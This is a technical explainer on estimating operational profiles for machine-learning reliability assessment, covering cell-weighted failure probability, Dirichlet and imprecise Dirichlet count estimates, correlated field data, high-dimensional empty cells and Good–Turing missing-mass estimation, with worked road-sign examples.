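# Estimating how often a machine-learning system will meet each region of its input space

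## Why does a reliability figure need the probability of each input cell?

The reliability of a machine-learning system depends on how likely it is to fail on the inputs it will receive in use. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of several classes, the usual figure is the probability that it gets the next input wrong. That probability depends on both the classifier and how often different inputs occur. Some assessment methods treat these two factors separately. The assessor divides the space of possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the classifier fails in each one, and adds up the results, weighting each region by the probability that the next input will fall in it. These weights are often harder to estimate than the failure rates.

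John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and his co-authors introduced the operational profile in 1987. Musa (1996) wrote in *The Operational Profile* that they aimed to make testing as realistic as possible and to have reliability measurements reflect that realism. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called the profile a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" and pointed out that if a deadline cuts testing short, a team that has tested in proportion to use will have tested the most-used operations the most. His profiles were lists of operations and their probabilities. In slides on a product that forwards telephone calls, Musa (1999) gave a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call with no pager involved, 0.17 to the same call unanswered and 0.15 to a fax call, with the rest of the list bringing the total to 1.

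Software engineers wanted the probability of each input cell because faults differ enormously in how often ordinary use triggers them. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, define the "size" of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on a randomly chosen test case, which depends on the operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs). They cite E. N. Adams's finding that about 30% of the faults in the systems he examined would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that use triggers every five years lowers it by 0.2. Judging reliability from a count of bugs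 therefore requires knowing how often users run into them.

When real use differs from assumed use, a system's reliability in the field can differ from what was predicted. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in beta testing differed from its developers' expectations, and attributes the gap to differences in operational profile. This explanation came after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but the mechanism hardly needs an experiment because it follows from the definition of the failure figure.

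### From single inputs to cells

A plant protection system, such as one that shuts down a reactor, acts only when something calls on it. Strigini and Littlewood therefore count its exposure in demands rather than hours, and express its reliability as a probability of failure per demand. A classifier fits the same scheme, with each input as one demand. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, call the resulting figure the probability of misclassification per input. Write it as λ. Then

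λ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx,

where the integral runs over the whole input space. I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The function f is the operational profile, here a probability density: its integral over any region is the probability that the next input lies there. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, the integral becomes a sum and f(x) is simply the probability of x. In words, λ is the total probability of all the inputs on which the classifier fails.

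Nobody can evaluate this integral directly for a realistic classifier, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. So the assessor cuts the input space into m cells that do not overlap and leave no gaps. Every input then lies in exactly one cell, and the integral splits into m smaller integrals. Let p_i be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, which is the integral of f over that cell. Inside the cell, the density f(x) equals p_i times the conditional density f(x | cell i), which describes where in the cell an input lies, given that it lies there at all. Since p_i is a constant, it comes out of the integral. What remains is

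λ_i = ∫ I(x) f(x | cell i) dx, taken over cell i,

the probability of failure given that the input has landed in cell i. Adding the cells together gives

λ = Σ p_i λ_i.

The sum is exact for any division of the space, coarse or fine, as long as both p_i and λ_i are correct. (A cell with p_i equal to zero has no well-defined λ_i, but it contributes nothing to the sum.) Small cells help in practice because it is easier to find the right label for a small region and to defend an assumption about how inputs spread within it.

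Zhao and colleagues built their reliability model for classifiers on this sum. They choose cells smaller than the distance between inputs of different true classes, so all inputs in a cell share one correct label if that distance is estimated well. They then estimate each p_i from data and each λ_i by running the classifier on random inputs from the cell, and combine the two into an estimate of λ with an upper confidence bound. Their running example is a challenge problem from Siemens Mobility in which the inputs are points in a unit square, which they divide into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 on a side. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the model and applied it to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground robot. An accurate profile is easy to build in two dimensions, but images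 have thousands, and Zhao and colleagues list building one in a high-dimensional input space first among the inherent difficulties of assessing deep-learning reliability.

A reliability figure needs the probability of each cell when the test inputs do not occur as often as they would in real use. If an assessor draws labelled test inputs at random from real use, the proportion of errors already estimates λ, because common inputs appear in the sample more often than rare ones. Zhao and colleagues accept this, but they object to the amount of data it requires. To be 95% confident that λ is below 0.0001, an assessor needs about 30,000 independent, correctly labelled inputs in a row without a failure. They also object that classifiers can fail on slightly altered versions of inputs they handle correctly, and one test per input will usually miss those failures. The cell model lets the assessor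 generate many inputs around each recorded one. The frequencies of the generated inputs then reflect the testing budget instead of real use, so the assessor has to weight the results from each cell by its probability, p_i.

### One classifier under two profiles

Suppose a classifier reads road signs from a vehicle's camera, and an assessor sorts its inputs into four cells by light and weather, though real cells would be far smaller. A delivery van works mostly by day in a dry city, while a freight lorry drives mostly at night in a wet region. Both use the same classifier, so the failure probabilities in the second column apply to both. The numbers are invented.

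| Cell | λ_i | p_i, van | p_i λ_i, van | p_i, lorry | p_i λ_i, lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.0007 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Rainy day | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.0010 | 0.20 | 0.0010 |
| Clear night | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| Rainy night | 0.100 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.40 | 0.0400 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | **λ = 0.0045** | 1.00 | **λ = 0.0441** |

The same classifier, with identical code and parameters, misreads about one sign in 222 for the van and one in 23 for the lorry. If the regulator's limit were one in a hundred, only the van would pass. Rainy nights make up 2% of the van's inputs but produce 44% of its failures, so an assessor cannot safely ignore a cell just because it is rare.

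Zhao cites a real evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Weighting the scores by task mix gives 87.3% for a user who sends nine tasks of the first sort for every one of the second, and 58.8% for a user with the opposite mix. These figures differ by almost thirty points, and which one applies depends on the user's profile. The evaluation used a more elaborate statistical model and illustrative profiles, so these percentages don't measure what actual users experience.

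### What happens inside a cell

The table uses the same rainy-night λ_i for the van and the lorry, but their inputs may be distributed differently within that cell. Suppose heavy rain occupies a tenth of the cell, and the classifier fails on every heavy-rain input there and on no others in the cell. If inputs spread evenly over the cell, λ_i is 0.10, as in the table. If half of the van's rainy-night inputs come from heavy rain, λ_i is 0.50 and the van's λ rises from 0.0045 to 0.0125, even though the cell probabilities are unchanged.

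The distribution of inputs within a cell is separate from the p_i and needs its own justification. Both versions of the model make the usual assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed within the cell. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that this is commonly right for small cells, where inputs differ only by noise, but they concede that the real situation may vary and that a safety case has to justify the assumption. Natural variation, such as changes in lighting, follows its own distribution, and there is no particular reason to expect that distribution to be uniform.

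Zhao's later work on language models keeps the same separation. The profile covers how often each request occurs, and a conditional model covers the wordings and formats in which users make it. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The experiments did not measure how often the bad formats occur in use, so the conditional model has to supply that information. Zhao also warns against double counting. If the profile already distinguishes two wordings, the assessor must not count the difference between them again as variation within a request.

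### Giving every cell the same weight

An assessor who has no profile and simply averages the cell failure probabilities is treating every cell as equally likely. Dong and colleagues define this average, (1/m) Σ λ_i, and note that the cell sum reduces to it when every p_i equals 1/m. For cells of equal size, that means a flat profile. For images, equal weights would make a cell full of static as likely as a cell containing a road sign.

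For the four cells above the plain average is 0.029, more than six times the van's λ and about two thirds of the lorry's. The gap between the two figures is

λ − (1/m) Σ λ_i = Σ (p_i − 1/m) λ_i.

The difference between λ and the unweighted average of the λ_i is positive when the classifier tends to fail in the busier cells and negative when it tends to fail in the quieter ones. This difference is zero for every classifier only if all cells are equally likely. Under any other profile the two figures can still agree, for instance if all the λ_i are equal, but an assessor cannot assume that they will. The average is not a conservative substitute for λ either, since it can be too high or too low.

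Both errors appear in the results of Zhao and colleagues. On the unit square, the plain average was 0.0030 and the estimated λ was 0.0049, about 64% higher. Errors tend to happen near the boundary between the two classes, which runs near the middle of the square, where the data are also densest. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the average was higher, at 0.107 compared with an estimated λ of 0.037. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the two were nearly equal, at 0.238 and 0.234. Dong and colleagues, who found a similar closeness in their own experiments, attribute this to a flatter profile. The image results are less trustworthy than those for the square because Zhao and colleagues tested only the cells with the highest estimated probability, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. In all these comparisons, λ itself depends on estimated weights.

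An assessor can estimate these probabilities in several ways. If there are few cells and many records of use, the assessor can count the recorded inputs in each cell and divide by the total. Kernel density estimation, which Zhao and colleagues used on the unit square, places a smooth bump of probability on every recorded input, so nearby cells receive some probability even if they contain no recorded inputs. For images, the assessor can first compress the inputs with an autoencoder and then fit a density to the resulting codes. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to turn each input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code.

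## How are cell probabilities counted from field data?

The estimate of p_i is n_i/n, where n is the number of recorded inputs and n_i is the number that fall in cell i. The inputs need no labels because the assessor only has to know which cell each one lies in, which is why Zhao and colleagues consider such data tractable to collect.

How accurate the estimate is depends mostly on how many inputs land in the cell. Write p for the true cell probability. If the recorded inputs are independent draws from the operational profile, n_i has a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1−p), so the proportion n_i/n has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a rare cell the useful quantity is the error relative to p:

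relative standard error = √((1−p)/(np)).

When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of inputs in the cell. An expected count of 100 gives a relative error of about 10%, and a count of 4 gives about 50%.

Setting the relative error to 0.1 and solving for n gives n = 100(1−p)/p. A cell of probability 0.01 needs 9,900 independent inputs, and a cell of probability 0.000001 needs roughly 100 million. A vehicle that read one road sign a minute, nonstop, would take 190 years to collect that many. Even then, the estimate would miss by more than one standard error, here 10%, about a third of the time. Being within 10% in 95% of cases takes nearly four times as much data, about 38,000 inputs for the first cell and 384 million for the second. Counting therefore works for a few coarse classes but not for partitions with far more cells than data.

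### Small counts and zero counts

The delivery van, with its four cells of light and weather, could plausibly log 100 signs without any from a rainy night. Rainy nights have a probability of 0.02, so 100 independent inputs miss them about 13% of the time. The count estimate for that cell is then zero, and putting zero into the formula for the standard error also gives zero. An assessor who accepted both zeros would drop the cell that produces 44% of the van's failures.

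The usual remedy is to add some prior weight to every cell. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over whole profiles, so each draw from it is a set of cell probabilities that add up to 1. Its density is proportional to the product of the terms p_i^(s·t_i − 1). The t_i are the assessor's prior guesses at the cell probabilities, which also add up to 1, and s is the weight of those guesses. The likelihood of the observed counts is the product of the terms p_i^(n_i). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, which gives another Dirichlet distribution with mean

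(n_i + s·t_i)/(n + s)

for cell i. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) interprets the prior terms as virtual observations, possibly fractional ones. With s = 2 and equal guesses for four cells, the assessor adds half an observation to each, and the estimate for rainy nights rises from 0 to 0.5/102, about 0.005.

Equal guesses depend on how the assessor draws the cells, so they are not neutral. If she splits rainy nights into light rain and heavy rain, there are five cells with a guess of 1/5 each. Rainy nights then receive 2/5 of the prior weight instead of 1/4, and their combined estimate rises from 0.005 to 0.008 with no new observations.

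Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, published in 1996, avoids the choice of t_i. The assessor fixes s and considers every possible set of guesses at once. As *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) sets out, letting t_i go to 0 and then to 1 produces the two ends of an interval for the cell:

n_i/(n + s) to (n_i + s)/(n + s).

The interval covers every proportion that could result from adding s extra records whose cells are unknown. Its width is s/(n + s) for every cell, and it does not change when the assessor splits other cells. The value of s determines how fast the two ends converge as data accumulate. Walley suggested 1 or 2, and according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021), s must be chosen independently of the data.

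For the van's log of 100 signs, with s = 2, the estimates are as follows.

| Cell | True p_i | n_i | n_i/n | Dirichlet mean, equal guesses | Imprecise Dirichlet interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.70 | 71 | 0.71 | 0.701 | 0.696 to 0.716 |
| Rainy day | 0.20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.196 to 0.216 |
| Clear night | 0.08 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.093 | 0.088 to 0.108 |
| Rainy night | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 to 0.0196 |

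Two of the four intervals miss the true value, although the sample is an ordinary one, because the intervals show how far the estimate depends on the prior guesses but leave out the chance variation in the counts. To account for both, an assessor has to compute a credible bound under each prior in the set and keep the most extreme. With all the prior weight on rainy nights, the 95% upper bound for that cell is about 0.046, well above 0.02.

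The four upper ends add up to about 1.06, so no profile can have all of them at once. To bound the failure probability, the assessor should give both extra records to a single cell. λ is 0.0026 if they go to clear days, where the classifier fails least, and 0.0045 if they go to rainy nights.

Reliability engineers have criticised Walley's values of s. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) deals with failures that hit several components together, where zero counts are common, and concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast from them. It proposes putting bounds on the prior guesses and letting s range over an interval too. Suppose an engineer is sure that rainy nights make up between 1% and 5% of the van's inputs, and gives that judgement a weight of between 50 and 200 observations. After no rainy nights in 100 signs, the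 lower end is (50 × 0.01)/150, or 0.003, and the upper end is (200 × 0.05)/300, or 0.033. The lower end stays above zero, and the interval contains the true value. Letting s vary also widens the result when the observed fraction falls outside the engineer's bounds, which is a useful warning that the two disagree. The method needs defensible bounds, which the engineer may not have for a new product.

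### Intervals in recent work on language models

Two recent papers on the reliability of language models use sets of priors, though neither counts a profile from a log. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply them to the model's probability of success on each type of task in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, the source of the GPT-4o scores that Zhao cites. In their main results, the profile weights are fixed at 0.149 for coding and 0.851 for reasoning, in proportion to the sizes of the benchmark datasets. They acknowledge that these weights are a stand-in for use and do not solve the problem of obtaining a profile. Dataset sizes reflect how many questions the compilers wrote, and users have no reason to send tasks in the same ratio.

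They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true weights. With small samples, the simplest of the estimators they compared was more accurate with better weights, as one would expect. It missed the true reliability of 0.586 by 0.0127 with dataset sizes as weights, by 0.0120 with the true weights with 20% noise added, and by 0.0078 with the true weights. With samples ten times larger, the errors were 0.0047, 0.0027 and 0.0068, so the true weights gave the largest error. The error that remains with the true weights must have another source, presumably the simulated test outcomes. The experiment does not separate that error from the error caused by wrong weights, so it is weak evidence about how much a wrong profile affects the estimate.

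Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply the imprecise Dirichlet interval to the profile, the probability of each class of demand. Their method counts the demands in each class from a usage log, then carries the interval into the failure probability of a system built from several language-model agents. Their case study is a pipeline that extracts official hazard statements for chemicals, with one class for substances that have a single hazard statement and another for those that have more. They had no usage log for this pipeline, so they declared a profile of 0.20 and 0.80 instead of using the Dirichlet formula. They also let the first probability range from 0.05 to 0.35, which widened the interval for the system's failure probability from 0.0264 to 0.0382.

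An interval that wide is far more cautious than one from the formula would be. With s = 2, the formula gives a width of 0.30 for a log of about five demands. Fifty demands would give a width of 0.04, but ordinary sampling error for a probability of 0.20 would still be about 0.11 either way at the 95% level. An assessor who carried forward only the imprecise Dirichlet interval from a log of that size would leave out most of the uncertainty.

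The case study divides substances into two classes by their number of hazard statements. That number is part of the correct output, so nobody can sort a log of incoming substances into the classes from the inputs alone. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest using a substitute such as molecular size. Cells meant for counting demands should be defined by properties that, like molecular size, are visible in the input.

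### Where the records come from

The counting methods described so far assume that the records are a fair sample of use. Zhao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their model and concede that it may not hold in practice. Developers often collect similar amounts of training data from each class, because they want the classifier to do well on all of them and may not know the future operational profile. Cell counts from such a dataset reflect how the developers collected the data rather than how often each cell will occur in use.

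For data that do represent use, Zhao and colleagues suggest records from earlier applications, simulations, and data that experts have scaled by hand. Once a system is in service, its own logs are the most direct source, but they contain only what someone chose to keep and the equipment managed to record. Zhao notes that deployment records are incomplete, important groups of tasks may be sparse in them, and recorded user feedback may be selective. A file of complaints, for example, over-represents the inputs on which the system failed. Rare conditions can also be under-recorded for physical reasons, since a storm that makes a sign hard to read may also cover the lens or interrupt the upload.

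If the van's logger loses half of its rainy-night inputs and nothing else, their share of the log falls from 0.02 to 0.0101. Collecting more records does not correct this error. After a million records, the standard error is 0.0001, a hundredth of the actual error. Neither the Dirichlet prior nor Walley's interval corrects the error, because both converge on the log's proportions as n grows.

Even complete records from an earlier deployment can describe a different use from the one being assessed. The van's log would put rainy nights at 2% for the freight lorry, which meets them 40% of the time. The same system's use can also change over time. A simulator can produce any number of rainy-night images, but someone has to set how often they occur, so counting them only recovers that setting. Simulation is therefore better evidence about what inputs look like in a given condition than about how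 common the condition is.

An expert can adjust a dataset by multiplying the number of records from a condition by a factor, such as doubling the winter images if the collection covered only half of the winter. An error in the factor affects the estimate for every cell that includes those records, and scaling can't help with a condition that has no records. But an expert may know something that is missing from a short log, such as that the van's depot closes at ten. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues expect assessors to start with a rough profile and refine it using execution logs, usage telemetry and expert adjustments as they become available. For language models, they cite a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive record so far.

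### Correcting a balanced dataset

An assessor can undo deliberate over-sampling if she knows how it was done, which is easiest when the logger's sampling rates are known. Suppose a logger saves one in a hundred daytime inputs and one in ten night-time inputs, and the log holds 9,000 daytime inputs and 10,000 night-time inputs. Night-time inputs make up 53% of the log. Dividing each count by its sampling rate gives 900,000 daytime inputs and 100,000 night-time inputs, so the night-time share in use is 10%. Zhao recommends targeted collection of rare but consequential demands, provided that the analysis takes the sampling design into account. The correction fails completely only for inputs that the logger never saves, because there are no counts to scale up.

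If the training set is balanced, the assessor usually has to get class frequencies from another source. Let π_k be the share of class k among the inputs met in use, and q_k its share of the dataset. Each image of class k then gets the weight π_k/q_k. The example below uses an invented dataset of 3,000 road signs.

| Class | Images | Share in use, π_k | Weight, π_k/q_k | Images taken at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
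| Speed limit | 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 200 |
| Stop | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 100 |
| Roadworks | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 500 |

The estimated probability of a night image from a plain count is 800/3,000, or 0.267. The weighted count of night images is 2.40 × 200 + 0.54 × 100 + 0.06 × 500 = 564, which gives an estimate of 564/3,000, or 0.188.

The effect is much larger for small cells. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, every cell is meant to have a single correct label, so all its images belong to one class k, and the corrected estimate is π_k times the fraction of that class's images that fall in the cell. If one cell has five speed-limit images and another has five roadworks images, the plain count gives both a probability of 0.0017. The corrected estimates are 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.004 for the first and 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001 for the second, a fortyfold difference.

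If the class frequencies are known, a balanced set gives better estimates for the cells of rare classes than an unselected sample of the same size. An unselected sample of 3,000 signs would contain about 60 roadworks signs, so a cell with 0.5% of that class would have an expected count of 0.3 images. In the balanced set, the expected count is five, which still means a relative error of about 45%.

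The correction assumes that, within each class, the dataset's images are distributed as they would be in use. This is a strong assumption, because the photographers may have gone out in good weather or thrown away blurred pictures, and class weights don't correct for either. Suppose the system is used in the freight lorry, where 70% of signs of every class appear at night. The corrected estimate is still 0.188. No choice of class frequencies could raise it to 0.7, because the highest night share in any class in the dataset is 0.5 and a weighted average cannot exceed that. The assessor would have to weight by class and light together, which requires a known frequency for each combination.

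The class frequencies also need a source. A road authority's inventory counts the signs beside its roads, whereas the profile describes the signs a vehicle passes. The two differ because vehicles pass signs on busy routes more often. If the frequency used for roadworks signs is too low by half, the probability of every roadworks cell is also too low by half.

### Near-copies

The standard errors above also assume that observations are independent, which is seldom true of field data. Zhao gives as examples duplicates in classifier datasets, images that share a source, and adjacent miles of driving that share route, weather and traffic. Video is an extreme case because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If one frame falls in the rainy-night cell, the next almost certainly does too.

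Suppose the data come in clusters of b inputs, such as the frames of one trip. Score each input 1 if it lies in the cell and 0 if it does not, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two inputs from the same cluster. Each score has variance p(1−p), and each pair within a cluster adds a covariance of ρp(1−p). Adding these up over all n inputs, with independent clusters, makes the variance of the proportion 1 + (b−1)ρ times what it would be for independent inputs. The sample is therefore worth

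n_eff = n / (1 + (b−1)ρ)

independent inputs. If ρ is 0, nothing is lost. If ρ is 1, every cluster consists of copies and n_eff is the number of clusters.

Suppose the van records 200 trips of 500 frames each, 100,000 frames in all, and ρ is 0.9 for the rainy-night cell, since weather and darkness usually last for a whole trip. The divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.9 = 450.1, so the effective sample size is 222. For a cell of probability 0.02, the relative standard error is 47%, whereas treating the frames as independent would give 2.2%. Recording at a higher frame rate would barely help, because even one frame per trip would give 200 independent inputs. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 4,400 trips. Scaling the counts down to the same effective size roughly corrects the imprecise Dirichlet interval, widening it from 0.00002 to 0.009.

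The correlation between observations has to be estimated separately for each cell, because a trip can stay in a weather cell for an hour but may pass through a small region of image space in a few frames. A cluster can also include trips by several vehicles, since ten vans driving through the same storm do not provide ten independent observations of the weather.

Tunctürk and colleagues had this problem in their failure data, where the same arithmetic applies. They submitted nine substances ten times each to three language models and lost three calls, which left 267 results. They put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. With about 30 calls per substance, a correlation of one half between calls on the same substance would make it 17. The actual pattern was close to the lower end of the range, since the weakest model's 30 failures were all ten runs on each of three substances. Counting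 substances instead of calls raised the upper end of the interval for the best model's failure probability from 0.036 to 0.335.

If the data are a log of trips, the assessor can resample whole trips instead of estimating ρ. She repeatedly draws a set of trips at random with replacement, recomputes the cell's proportion for each set, and uses the standard deviation of those proportions as the standard error. The bootstrap that Zhao and colleagues describe for their density estimate resamples individual data points. That would be right for independent inputs, but for a video log, whose frames are correlated, it would make the standard error far too small.

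## Why do most cells contain no data, and what probability can they be given?

In the four-cell example, only one cell had a count of zero, and a small prior weight was enough to give it a nonzero probability. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, each cell has to be small enough to hold a single true class. For images, almost all cells that small have a count of zero, however good the log is.

The reason is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting each of d axes into b intervals gives

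b × b × … × b = b^d cells.

Dividing each side of the unit square into 250 intervals gave 62,500 cells. A third axis would raise that to 15.6 million, and a fourth to 3.9 billion. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel needs its own axis. Splitting each axis only once, into dark and light, gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Since n recorded inputs can occupy at most n cells, the 70,000 digits in MNIST occupy fewer than one cell in 10^231.

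Using larger cells does not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues estimated a separation of 0.369 between the classes in MNIST and tested norm balls of radius 0.3. A norm ball contains all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input, where distance is the largest change in any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, such a ball spans 0.6 of the scale in every pixel, so their model allows cells no coarser than about two divisions per pixel.

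### Cells that stay empty and cells that have yet to fill

Some empty cells contain only static or other patterns that no camera will ever record. Others contain ordinary images that the van has not recorded yet, such as a stop sign on a rainy night from a new angle. Dong and colleagues expect most empty cells to "remain empty forever", since few small cells correspond to physically plausible images and fewer still to images that can occur in a given application. They give no measurements, but arithmetic alone supports this claim. A camera that recorded a billion images a second for thirty years would collect about 10^18, which could fill at most one in 10^218 of the dark-and-light cells.

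Some empty cells will never receive an input and so add nothing to λ, but others just haven't received one yet and may contribute failures. Both kinds have a count of zero, so we cannot tell them apart by their counts. Dong and colleagues ignore the distinction for simplicity. Their model labels every empty cell by a majority vote of the classifier's own outputs on random inputs from the cell. For a cell of static, that label is meaningless, which is harmless only if the cell's weight is close to zero.

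### How many cells can real images reach?

Images use very few of the possible combinations of pixel values, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and objects have regular shapes. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe how the data vary. One standard test collection has 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two variables) and the lighting (one) change from picture to picture, so the collection's intrinsic dimension should be 3.

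Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number for popular datasets from the distances between images. If data fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance r of an image grows as r^d. Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate at that image, from its k nearest neighbours, is

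[ (1/(k−1)) Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]^(−1), summed over j from 1 to k−1.

In many dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the nearest neighbours are all at about the same distance. This makes the logarithms small and the estimate large. Pope and colleagues combined the values from all the images and repeated the calculation for k between 3 and 20.

The last column of the table below, calculated from their estimates, shows how intrinsic dimension affects the number of cells. If plausible images lie on or near a d-dimensional surface, halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells the surface passes through by about 2^d.

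| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Growth in reachable cells when cell width halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 128 to 8,192 times |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 8,192 to 67 million times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 67 million to 9 trillion times |

These factors are tiny compared with 2^784, so only a tiny fraction of all cells are reachable. The reachable cells can still far outnumber the records. For example, dividing each of 13 directions into ten parts gives 10^13 cells, and a million records would occupy at most one in ten million of them.

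These estimates are rough. Pope and colleagues checked their method on dog pictures from an image generator with ten inputs free to vary, and the estimates settled around 10. But the result can depend on k, and they could not confirm that real images meet the method's assumptions, such as an even density within each small neighbourhood. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on MNIST's images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. On the sculpted face, all eight gave values above the accepted 3, the highest being 26.

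*Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) reports three estimates of intrinsic dimension for each of two datasets, ranging from 13 to 37 for MNIST and from 9 to 28 for CIFAR10. An assessor can't calculate the number of reachable cells from such estimates. An error of ten in the dimension changes the growth factor about a thousandfold, and even a correct factor gives only the growth in the number of cells, not the starting number.

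Noise worsens the problem for very small cells. Pope and colleagues raised the intrinsic dimension of real datasets by adding random noise. A camera's sensor also adds noise to every pixel, so even photographs of one unchanging scene would scatter in all directions if the cells were narrower than the noise.

### Why adding a constant to every count fails

The Dirichlet estimate for the van added half an observation to each of four cells. Suppose instead that there are 10^8 cells and 10^4 recorded inputs, and the assessor adds one observation to each cell. At least 10^8 − 10^4 cells are empty, and the counts now total 10^8 + 10^4. The empty cells together receive at least

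(10^8 − 10^4)/(10^8 + 10^4) = 0.9998

of the probability. A cell with one recorded input gets 2/(10^8 + 10^4), or about 0.00000002, when its share of the log is 0.0001.

Adding a smaller constant to each cell changes the estimate but does not make it better justified. With a total prior weight of s = 2 spread evenly over all the cells, the empty cells together receive a probability of about 0.0002. To give them 5%, the assessor would have to add about 0.000005 to each cell, and the method provides no basis for choosing that number. Walley's interval does not help either, because with s = 2 it puts the total probability of the empty cells below 0.0002, even if every input in the log fell in a different cell.

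Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, compared methods on twenty simulated datasets with frequencies like those of words, where a few types are common and most are rare. They measured the typical ratio between estimated and true probabilities for types seen up to ten times. Adding one half to each count was off by a factor of about 3, and adding a tiny amount by a factor of about 400. Their own method, a version of the estimate described next, was off by 15%. The additive methods were this far off even though Gale and Sampson gave them the true number of types.

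### Estimating the total from cells seen once

The missing mass is the total probability of all empty cells, which is also the probability that the next input lands in one of them. Alan Turing worked out how to estimate such a quantity during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that the German navy's operators picked part of their Enigma key from a book of three-letter sequences and tended to reuse entries, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted the probability that the current entry had already been used. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953 with Turing's permission.

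Let f₁ be the number of cells that contain exactly one recorded input. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

f₁/n.

The estimate f₁/n works because each logged input can stand in for a new one. The inputs are independent draws, so we can remove each in turn and check whether the other n − 1 leave its cell empty. This happens exactly when the removed input was alone in its cell, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

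The algebra also shows how large the bias is. Cell i is empty with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected missing mass is Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n. The cell holds exactly one input with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), so the expected value of f₁/n is Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves

Σ p_i² (1 − p_i)^(n−1),

which is never negative. It equals the expected total probability of the cells seen once, divided by n, so it cannot exceed 1/n. On average the estimate therefore errs slightly on the high side, which is the safer side. A cell that no input can reach adds zero to every one of these sums, so the assessor doesn't have to know how many such cells there are.

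In Gale and Sampson's linguistic example, 120 types of string occurred once in a sample of 30,902 strings of speech sounds. The estimated missing mass is 120/30,902 = 0.0039, so about 39 of the next 10,000 strings should be of types not yet seen. The next table applies the estimate to two invented logs, each with 10^4 inputs in a partition of 10^8 cells.

| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied cells | 600 | 9,400 |
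| Cells with exactly one input | 100 | 9,000 |
| Missing mass, one observation added per cell | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Missing mass, s = 2 spread evenly | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Missing mass, Good–Turing | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Inputs in log A often fall in the same cells and those in log B rarely do, but only the Good–Turing estimate reflects this difference. If no two images in a log share a cell, f₁ equals n and the estimate is 1. That is about right for very fine cells, where the next image will almost certainly fall in a new cell.

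Any probability given to the empty cells must come from the occupied ones, and Good–Turing reduces the smallest counts most. It treats a cell seen once as having 2f₂/f₁ observations, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of cells seen once and twice. Gale and Sampson checked this on pairs of adjacent words in 44 million words of news text, randomly split into halves. Pairs that occurred once in the first half occurred an average of 0.448 times in the second, close to the 0.446 that the formula predicted. Plain counting would have overstated their probability by a factor of more than two.

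### How far off can the estimate be?

McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no more than

f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/n).

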